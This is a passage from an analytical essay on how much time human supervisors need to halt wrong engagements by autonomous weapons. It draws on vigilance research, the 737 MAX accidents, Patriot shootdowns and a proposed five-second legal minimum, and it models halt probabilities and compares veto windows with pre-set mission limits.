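The rarity of a signal has a separate effect on how people respond. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When such rows were rarer, people missed a larger share of them but raised fewer false alarms. Even at 2%, a larger disk appeared every 100 seconds on average, whereas a crew supervising an automatic battery might go years without seeing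 it pick a wrong target.

### Doubt and the cost of a wrong halt

The stricter standard that watchers adopt need not be a failing. If nearly every attack the machine starts is correct, an odd-looking one is still probably correct, and a needless halt can get people killed. Signal detection theory, which researchers have used to study vigilance since the 1960s, gives a rule for how much evidence a supervisor should ask for. The supervisor should halt the engagement when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to come from a wrong engagement as from a correct one, where

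*β* = (1 − *p*)/*p* × *C*(halt)/*C*(miss)

Here *p* is the share of engagements that are wrong, *C*(halt) is the loss from stopping a correct one and *C*(miss) is the loss from letting a wrong one run. The table shows the rule applied to an invented supervisor who can tell wrong engagements from correct ones fairly well, with a sensitivity of 2 on Douer and Meyer's scale.

| Wrong engagements | A needless halt is | Wrong engagements halted | Correct engagements halted |
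|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | as bad as a miss | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | as bad as a miss | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | as bad as a miss | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | a tenth as bad | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | twice as bad | 5% | 0.01% |

The supervisor's eyesight and skill are the same in every row. When wrong engagements become rare, this person lets nine in ten of them through, with good reason. Laboratory tests in which half the trials call for a stop correspond to the first row, so they will greatly overstate how many wrong engagements the same person would halt on a real watch.

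The last two rows show the effect of fear. A supervisor who expects a court martial for stopping a correct engagement, or who pictures a missile hitting the ship, treats a needless halt as a worse mistake than failing to stop a wrong engagement, and so rarely halts needlessly. Commanders can change this by deciding in advance how serious each mistake is relative to the other. Vigilance experiments give only indirect support for the size of the effect, because a false report about a clock or a disk harms nobody.

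Doubt also slows live responses. A supervisor who isn't sure can wait for another radar sweep or a radio reply, and each wait adds seconds to any eventual halt. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, the time to halt the engagement runs out while the supervisor is still checking. In the records, this case looks the same as one in which the supervisor noticed nothing.

### Relay through a chain of command

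Laboratory times don't include relaying messages. In a crew, each message between the operator and an officer takes time and may go unheard, so relaying raises both the average response time and the chance that no halt takes effect. Suppose each message takes 3 seconds and one in ten is lost. With one officer between the operator and the switch, there are two messages, which take 6 seconds, and both get through 81% of the time. With two officers, there are four messages, which take 12 seconds, and all four get through only 66% of the time. If one message is lost and someone notices the silence after 10 seconds and repeats it, the halt still happens, but after 25 seconds instead of 12.

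A chain can also pass on the same mistake several times. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case from August 2009, when Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. His platoon was twenty hours into a firefight when radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

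Ramos had no reason to wait, because every report agreed. He couldn't see what the snipers saw, and a report of "movement" doesn't convey how sure the observer was. An officer who receives several such reports may treat them as independent even if the second observer was looking for what the first had just announced. The officer is then less likely to order a halt at all, however fast the radio is.

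### The 737 MAX and the pilot's assumed response

Boeing based its safety assessment of the 737 MAX airliner partly on an assumption about how quickly pilots would stop a malfunction. New software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser (the horizontal surface at the tail) when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. One faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to flip two cutout switches.

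After two crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and take "immediate action" to counter it. The NTSB's report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), gives no number of seconds. The assumption came from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and Boeing used it for all its models. It helped Boeing to classify the malfunction as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined how much protection the design needed.

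Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator that reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, without the sensor fault that caused it. In service, the fault also set off the stall warning, which shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of these problems to deal with first.

Three crews met the fault, and they responded in three ways:

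- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the pilots countered several movements, noticed the pattern and used the cutout switches. They landed safely.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, another crew countered the software more than 20 times in six minutes. They didn't fully counter the last few movements, and the crash killed all 189 people on board.
- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the first movement lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began to trim the nose back up about 3 seconds after it ended. The crew later used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The switches were apparently back on shortly before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board.

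The accident crews countered the first movements within seconds, but they took longer to recognise that one system was causing the movements and that they had to disconnect it. A weapon supervisor could make the same mistake by vetoing one launch after another while leaving the battery in automatic mode.

The NTSB concluded that the assumptions Boeing used to certify the aircraft hadn't adequately allowed for the effect of several alerts at once, and said they differed from what the crews experienced. Its findings were preliminary, and it left judgment of the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations.

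It recommended that manufacturers who assume an immediate response consider every alert that could accompany the fault. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking such assumptions, a need that a joint study by the FAA and industry had identified in 2002. A comparable test of a weapon would feed a realistic fault to its radar or identification system, let all the resulting symbols and alarms appear, and time how long a crew that had not been warned took to stop the attack. Testing the crew with a single wrong symbol and no other alerts would repeat Boeing's mistake.

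## Measured halt times compared with veto windows

There are no published results from a weapon test of that kind, so each veto window has to be compared with the times people needed for other tasks. The windows in this table come from the earlier worked examples, which assumed round values for range and speed.

| Engagement | Veto window | Most relevant measured time | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
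| Close-in gun | 5 to 10 s before the first round | 0.56 s to spot a known pattern and start pulling a trigger | Laboratory |
| Missile defence | 0.7 to 54 s before launch; 17 s if the battery fires early and the interceptor can destroy itself | 9 to 20 s for the USS Carney's crew to engage a ballistic missile | Live (captain's estimate) |
| Missile defence | As above | Almost 5 min or longer without an order to stop, USS Gettysburg | Live (lower limit) |
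| Counter-drone | 40 s for one drone; 4 s each for ten | 7 to 12 s to take in the positions of cars in a traffic scene | Laboratory |
| Loitering munition | 6.5 to 10 s once the dive begins | 2.7 s on average to take over an automated car after an alarm | Mostly simulator |
| Loitering munition | As above | 3.1 s (median) to take over a car on a motorway | Live |
| Area search | Up to hours with a working link; none without one | Almost 5 min to notice that a drone was circling | Simulator |
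| Area search | As above | 20 s to review a proposed target in Gaza | Live (one officer's account) |

None of these is a complete halt time, and most leave out the time needed to recognise that the machine has chosen a wrong target. A time shorter than the veto window therefore doesn't prove that a veto would work, but a longer one is more informative because the missing steps would usually add to it. One operator can't judge ten drones in 4 seconds each if understanding each one takes 7 seconds. With a single drone, the operator has time for a check and perhaps a radio call.

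A prepared operator could press a button well before the gun fired its first round, but only if they already had evidence that the target was wrong. In missile defence, the veto window varies so much that the battery's firing policy matters more than the operator's reaction time.

An area-search weapon such as LOCAAS has a veto window after launch only if it has a data link. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes another weapon of this kind, an anti-ship Tomahawk that the US Navy developed in the 1980s. It flew towards a ship beyond the horizon, switched on its radar and picked a target by itself. The Navy never fired it at an enemy.

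### The chance of a successful halt

Comparing a typical time with a typical window hides the slow cases. The chance of a successful halt takes them into account:

*P*(halt) = *q* × *P*(*T* < *W*)

Here *q* is the chance that the operator notices the error and recognises it as an error. *P*(*T* < *W*) is the chance that an operator who has done so completes the halt in time. The inputs below are illustrative.

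Response times have a long tail of slow cases, so an ordinary bell curve fits them badly. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, usually fits better. It needs only a median, *m*, and a log standard deviation, *σ*, which describes the spread. The chance of finishing in time is then

*P*(*T* < *W*) = Φ((ln *W* − ln *m*)/*σ*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a median of 2.5 seconds, a log standard deviation of 0.5 and a window of 5 seconds, the steps are:

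1. ln 5 − ln 2.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693
2. 0.693 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.39
3. Φ(1.39) ≈ 0.92

The operator halts about 92% of the errors they notice, or half of them if the median halt time is 5 seconds.

A log standard deviation of 0.5 means that about two-thirds of the times lie between 0.6 and 1.6 times the median. The braking studies described earlier, with an average of 1.1 seconds and one driver in twenty above 2.0 seconds, imply a value of about 0.4. The time taken to recognise a wrong target probably varies more than braking time, so 0.5 may be too low. At 0.8, the 92% falls to 81%. EE World, an engineering trade publication, similarly argues from the wide spread of takeover times in the driving simulator described earlier that designers should allow for the full range rather than the median.

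The next table applies the formula to several of the windows above, with *σ* set to 0.5. The 12-second median matches the invented crew in the opening example.

| Window | Median 2.5 s | Median 5 s | Median 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s (fast missile, time kept for a second shot) | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 4 s (one of ten drones) | 83% | 33% | 1% |
| 10 s (diving munition) | 99.7% | 92% | 36% |
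| 17 s (early launch, interceptor can destroy itself) | over 99.9% | 99% | 76% |
| 54 s (latest possible launch) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The veto window has to be about 2.3 times the median halt time for operators to halt 95% of noticed errors, and 3.2 times the median for them to halt 99%.

These figures assume a fixed window. If *W* also has a log standard deviation of 0.5 and varies independently of *T*, the spread in the formula becomes √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, and the 92% falls to 84%. In practice, *T* may well rise as *W* falls, because a crowded screen and a fast target can lengthen the halt while shortening the window. That would reduce the 84% further.

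An operator who notices few errors will halt few of them, however fast the operator or long the window. Suppose a fast operator, with a median halt time of 2.5 seconds, notices 30% of errors and halts 92% of those within a 5-second window. This operator halts 0.30 × 0.92, or about 28%, of all wrong engagements. A slower operator, with a median of 5 seconds, who notices 90% of errors and halts half of those in time, halts 0.90 × 0.50, or 45%. Doubling the fast operator's window to 10 seconds raises the 28% only to 30%, and a longer window cannot raise it further because the operator notices only 30% of errors.

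A value as low as 30% is plausible. In the vigilance experiments described earlier, some groups eventually missed almost half of the signals. The calculation for a supervisor who expects one wrong engagement in a hundred gave 10% when a needless halt was counted as bad as a miss.

### The five-second proposal

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require a window of at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Operational commanders could waive the minimum if a mission required it, provided Congress was notified. The law would exempt defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay. ARI compares the arrangement to the rules for notifying Congress of cyber operations and covert action.

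ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives Trophy and Iron Fist as examples of the exclusions. These systems protect vehicles from rockets and anti-tank missiles by defeating them within milliseconds, too fast for a human veto. The exclusions would also cover systems that shoot down mortar shells and other incoming weapons. The five-second veto window would apply by default to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time wasn't critical. Commanders could require a longer window, for instance where many civilians were present.

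ARI wants a person to be in the loop normally, but a rule that only sets a five-second minimum could also allow a weapon to attack at the fifth second unless somebody objects. In that case, a supervisor with a median halt time of 5 seconds would stop half of the errors they notice. If the weapon has to wait for approval instead, the minimum mainly prevents instant approval, and an operator who stops thinking after one second can still approve the attack four seconds later. The rule would also have to cover simultaneous attacks, because an operator handling four countdowns at once has only 1.25 seconds for each.

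#### The evidence from driving

ARI bases its five-second minimum largely on research into automated cars. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, and that extra time then brings diminishing returns. It presents the five-second minimum as deliberately conservative.

Lu and colleagues, whose traffic experiment ARI cites, found that errors levelled off only with clips of 7 to 12 seconds, and they didn't test a five-second clip. In a pilot study, seven people watched traffic and pressed a key when they felt ready to take over safely. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and the minimum was three.

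A 2015 simulator experiment by Mok and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues also describe, offers better support for five seconds. Few drivers got safely through a hazardous situation with 2 seconds' warning, while those with 5 or 8 seconds drove considerably more safely. But *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, which compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds, found that drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they had been driving all along. Lu, Happee and de Winter estimate that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness.

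If the median halt time were 7 seconds, with the same spread as before, a five-second window would be long enough to halt 25% of noticed errors, and halting 95% would require about 16 seconds. The conversion is rough because regaining awareness of a road differs from vetoing an attack.

ARI also argues that waiting more than about ten seconds has real drawbacks, citing research on combat identification. The source in its bibliography is Bryant and Smith's *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011). In the relevant experiment, 24 people played a foot soldier in a simulation and tried to shoot only enemies. A hand-held display showed the positions of friendly soldiers, either in real time or ten seconds late. When the positions were late, participants shot significantly more friendly soldiers, whether or not they knew about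 the delay. The share of enemies they shot did not fall significantly.

The ten seconds in that experiment were the age of the data, not extra time to decide, so the result doesn't set an upper limit on a decision window. It does show a danger in relying on a veto. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 km in ten seconds, and an operator who spends five seconds studying its old position doesn't get better information by doing so.

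#### The evidence from Patriot

ARI's other main evidence is the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. ARI's figure of less than ten seconds for the Tornado case conflicts with the RAF board's figure of one minute, so the accident is probably a poor example of a veto window that was too short.

ARI states that at ten seconds or less, an operator can't process a recommendation and override it in time. By that standard, its own five-second minimum is too short. ARI partly concedes this in its essay, writing that a five-second floor "doesn't fix that problem, but it can make a fix possible". Its proposal adds that operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. This is a reasonable defence of five seconds as an improvement on almost no time, but it doesn't show that a legal guarantee of five seconds would make an operator's control effective.

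The exclusion for defensive systems creates a bigger problem. In both Patriot accidents, the system classified an aircraft as an incoming missile, so the exclusion would probably have applied. If the exclusion depends on the system's classification, the five-second delay won't apply to an aircraft misclassified as a missile. A rule based on measured speed and time to impact, like the variable delay suggested earlier, would depend less on that classification.

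The Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act (H.R. 9729), introduced in the House of Representatives on 17 July 2026, would similarly exempt missile defence and other systems that intercept incoming weapons, according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*. It would require human oversight, approval or a human in the loop for other lethal uses. For five years, the Pentagon would also have to verify targets against a second source not generated by AI alone. This check could reveal errors that an operator would miss however long they looked at the weapon's own display. It would be easiest to make before an engagement begins.

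### Control set before activation

Some military writers want people to make most of their decisions before they switch the weapon on. Deveraux argues that people control an autonomous weapon by designing it, giving it a mission and choosing when and where to use it. In his scheme, a trained and certified staff plans the attack and a commander with the right authority approves it. He would count that process as the "appropriate" human judgment that the Pentagon's directive requires, even if nobody could intervene afterwards.

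The plan would set flight paths, engagement areas and the time a weapon may operate without human contact. It could also forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. Deveraux doubts that last-second supervision achieves much in missile defence, because operators tend to trust the machine and have little time to intervene. The low probabilities calculated above support his doubt for the shortest windows, but not for a slow drone or a munition that can circle.

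The Small Wars Journal article, by a retired Army general and the head of a defence technology company, makes a similar case. In its example, a commander authorises a weapon to attack armoured vehicles for one hour within fixed boundaries, and sets a confidence threshold and abort procedures in advance. The article argues that an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to approve each target may click only as a formality.

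Limits on area and duration can prevent more errors than a veto. Suppose two civilian vehicles an hour enter a search area for every 100 square kilometres it covers, and the weapon mistakes one in a hundred of them for a target.

| Mission | Civilian vehicles encountered | Wrong attacks per mission |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for 4 hours, no veto | 8 | 0.08 |
| The same, with a veto that halts 28% of errors | 8 | 0.058 |
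| 50 km² for 1 hour, no veto | 1 | 0.01 |
| The same, with the veto | 1 | 0.007 |

In this example, the tighter limits prevent seven-eighths of the wrong attacks, while the veto prevents just over a quarter. The smaller search would also find only an eighth as many real targets if those arrive in the same way, so a commander has to decide how much of the mission to give up.

Better recognition software would reduce the errors too. The Small Wars Journal article cites a retired general's recollection that a tank gunner could qualify by identifying 80% of vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% on recognition tasks. At that accuracy, software would still misidentify about 12 of every 1,000 vehicles, and it may do worse in smoke or against camouflage than in a test.

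A weapon's limits on duration and area still hold when its recognition software is wrong, because a clock and a navigation system enforce them. A limit on target type depends on the recognition software itself, so a weapon restricted to tanks could attack a van that the software labels as a tank. In one of Deveraux's scenarios, loitering munitions watch an enemy supply route and may attack any group of three or more vehicles, which would include three lorries carrying food aid.

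Deveraux writes that if armed forces adopt these weapons, some mission will inevitably go wrong. He proposes investigations and a shared record of mishaps, modelled on aviation safety, which would help prevent later errors but wouldn't stop an attack already under way.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) develops the idea of advance decisions further by proposing an *advance control directive*, in which commanders would authorise what an autonomous system may do when they can't intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they later couldn't decide for themselves.

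To prepare the directive, commanders would rehearse with the system in a simulation that slowed fast engagements to a speed people can follow and sped up long, uneventful patrols. Running a 10-second engagement at a tenth of its real speed would give the commander 100 seconds to study it and look for mistakes that nobody would catch in real time. Devitt also argues that a commander who receives partial or misleading information can't give valid approval, much as a badly informed patient can't give valid consent. A staff that hid a weapon's known weaknesses would therefore undermine the directive.

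Devitt's comparison with medicine also supplies the best evidence against relying on such plans. She cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and the document doesn't cover what happens. She warns military planners to take this seriously. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind, and that its designers can restrict it to a few well-understood functions.

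That reply is convincing for a simple machine in a simple place, such as a mine that attacks only submarines in deep water. It is less convincing on a road or in crowded airspace, where the surroundings change. The Tornado's crew didn't know that their identification equipment had failed, and a plan that relied on it would have contained the same error. A veto remains useful for events the planners didn't imagine, if someone is watching and has enough time to act.

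### Added delay and stopping by default

The drawbacks of giving an operator more time depend on why time is short. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes time that is inherently scarce from time that an organisation makes scarce. Its example of the first is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives within 30 minutes of launch. AI might detect the launch sooner, but officials would then have to check whether the detection was real, which could use up the minutes saved. Its example of the second is the reported target reviews in Gaza, where an intelligence source described pressure from above to approve more targets.

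Commanders can create time pressure themselves, or an incoming missile can create it. This distinction comes from work on systems that advise people, but it also applies to weapons that fire by themselves. Commanders can add a delay with little military disadvantage when they created the pressure. When the pressure comes from a missile travelling at 900 metres per second, a five-second delay lets it get 4.5 km closer.

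The table compares several changes for a hypothetical supervisor who notices 30% of errors and has a 5-second veto window and a median halt time of 5 seconds.

| Change | Errors noticed | Noticed errors halted in time | All errors halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Five more seconds before each attack | 30% | 92% | 28% |
| Halt time cut in half | 30% | 92% | 28% |
| Independent evidence on the display | 90% | 50% | 45% |
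| Independent evidence and five more seconds | 90% | 92% | 83% |

Doubling the window has the same effect as halving the halt time because only the ratio between them matters. When the threat makes a longer window impossible, a designer can still shorten the halt time by putting the switch within the operator's reach, removing confirmation prompts or letting the operator act without asking an officer. The assumed increase in noticing from 30% to 90% is large, and no experiment described here shows that a new display would achieve it.

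Lengthening the veto window may also stop fewer errors than the formula predicts, because supervisors may respond more slowly when they have more time, as drivers often do when taking over an automated car. If doubling the window to 10 seconds raises the median halt time from 5 to 7 seconds, the supervisor stops 76% of noticed errors, compared with 92% if the median stays at 5.

A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only when the operator approves, so it stops by default. Suppose an operator leaves one request in five unanswered because they are busy or distracted, and recognises 30% of the errors in the requests they do look at. Out of 100 requests for wrong attacks, the operator leaves 20 unanswered and recognises 24 of the other 80 as errors. If the weapon waits for approval, none of those 44 attacks happens. If it attacks unless vetoed, the 20 unanswered attacks go ahead, and with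 92% of vetoes arriving in time, the operator stops only 22.

In both arrangements, the operator lets through the 56 attacks they looked at and believed to be correct. Stopping by default therefore protects against distraction and late answers but not automation bias. It also blocks one in five correct attacks, which matters most when defending against incoming missiles.

The same choice arises when a weapon loses contact with its operator. Deveraux reads American policy as requiring a weapon to destroy itself or return to base if it can't complete its mission within the set limits and can't get new instructions. The diving munition in the earlier example would still have had room to pull away if it had broken off its attack as soon as it lost its radio link. But if weapons always did this, an enemy could protect every target by jamming the link.

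ARI calls the loss of communications the strongest operational case for autonomy and also one of the most dangerous conditions for it, because no person can step in. A designer could make a jammed weapon break off its attack unless the target is something civilians seldom resemble, such as an active air-defence radar.

A missile battery can't wait for approval of each shot when it has only a few seconds to fire, but its automatic mode could expire unless the crew renewed it every few minutes. Renewal would be quick and routine, and would take place outside any engagement. It would remind the crew which mode they were in, which would help guard against a mix-up like the one in the second Patriot accident. The designer would have to make the prompt to renew hard to miss, because a battery that dropped out of automatic mode during a raid could leave the people it protects undefended.
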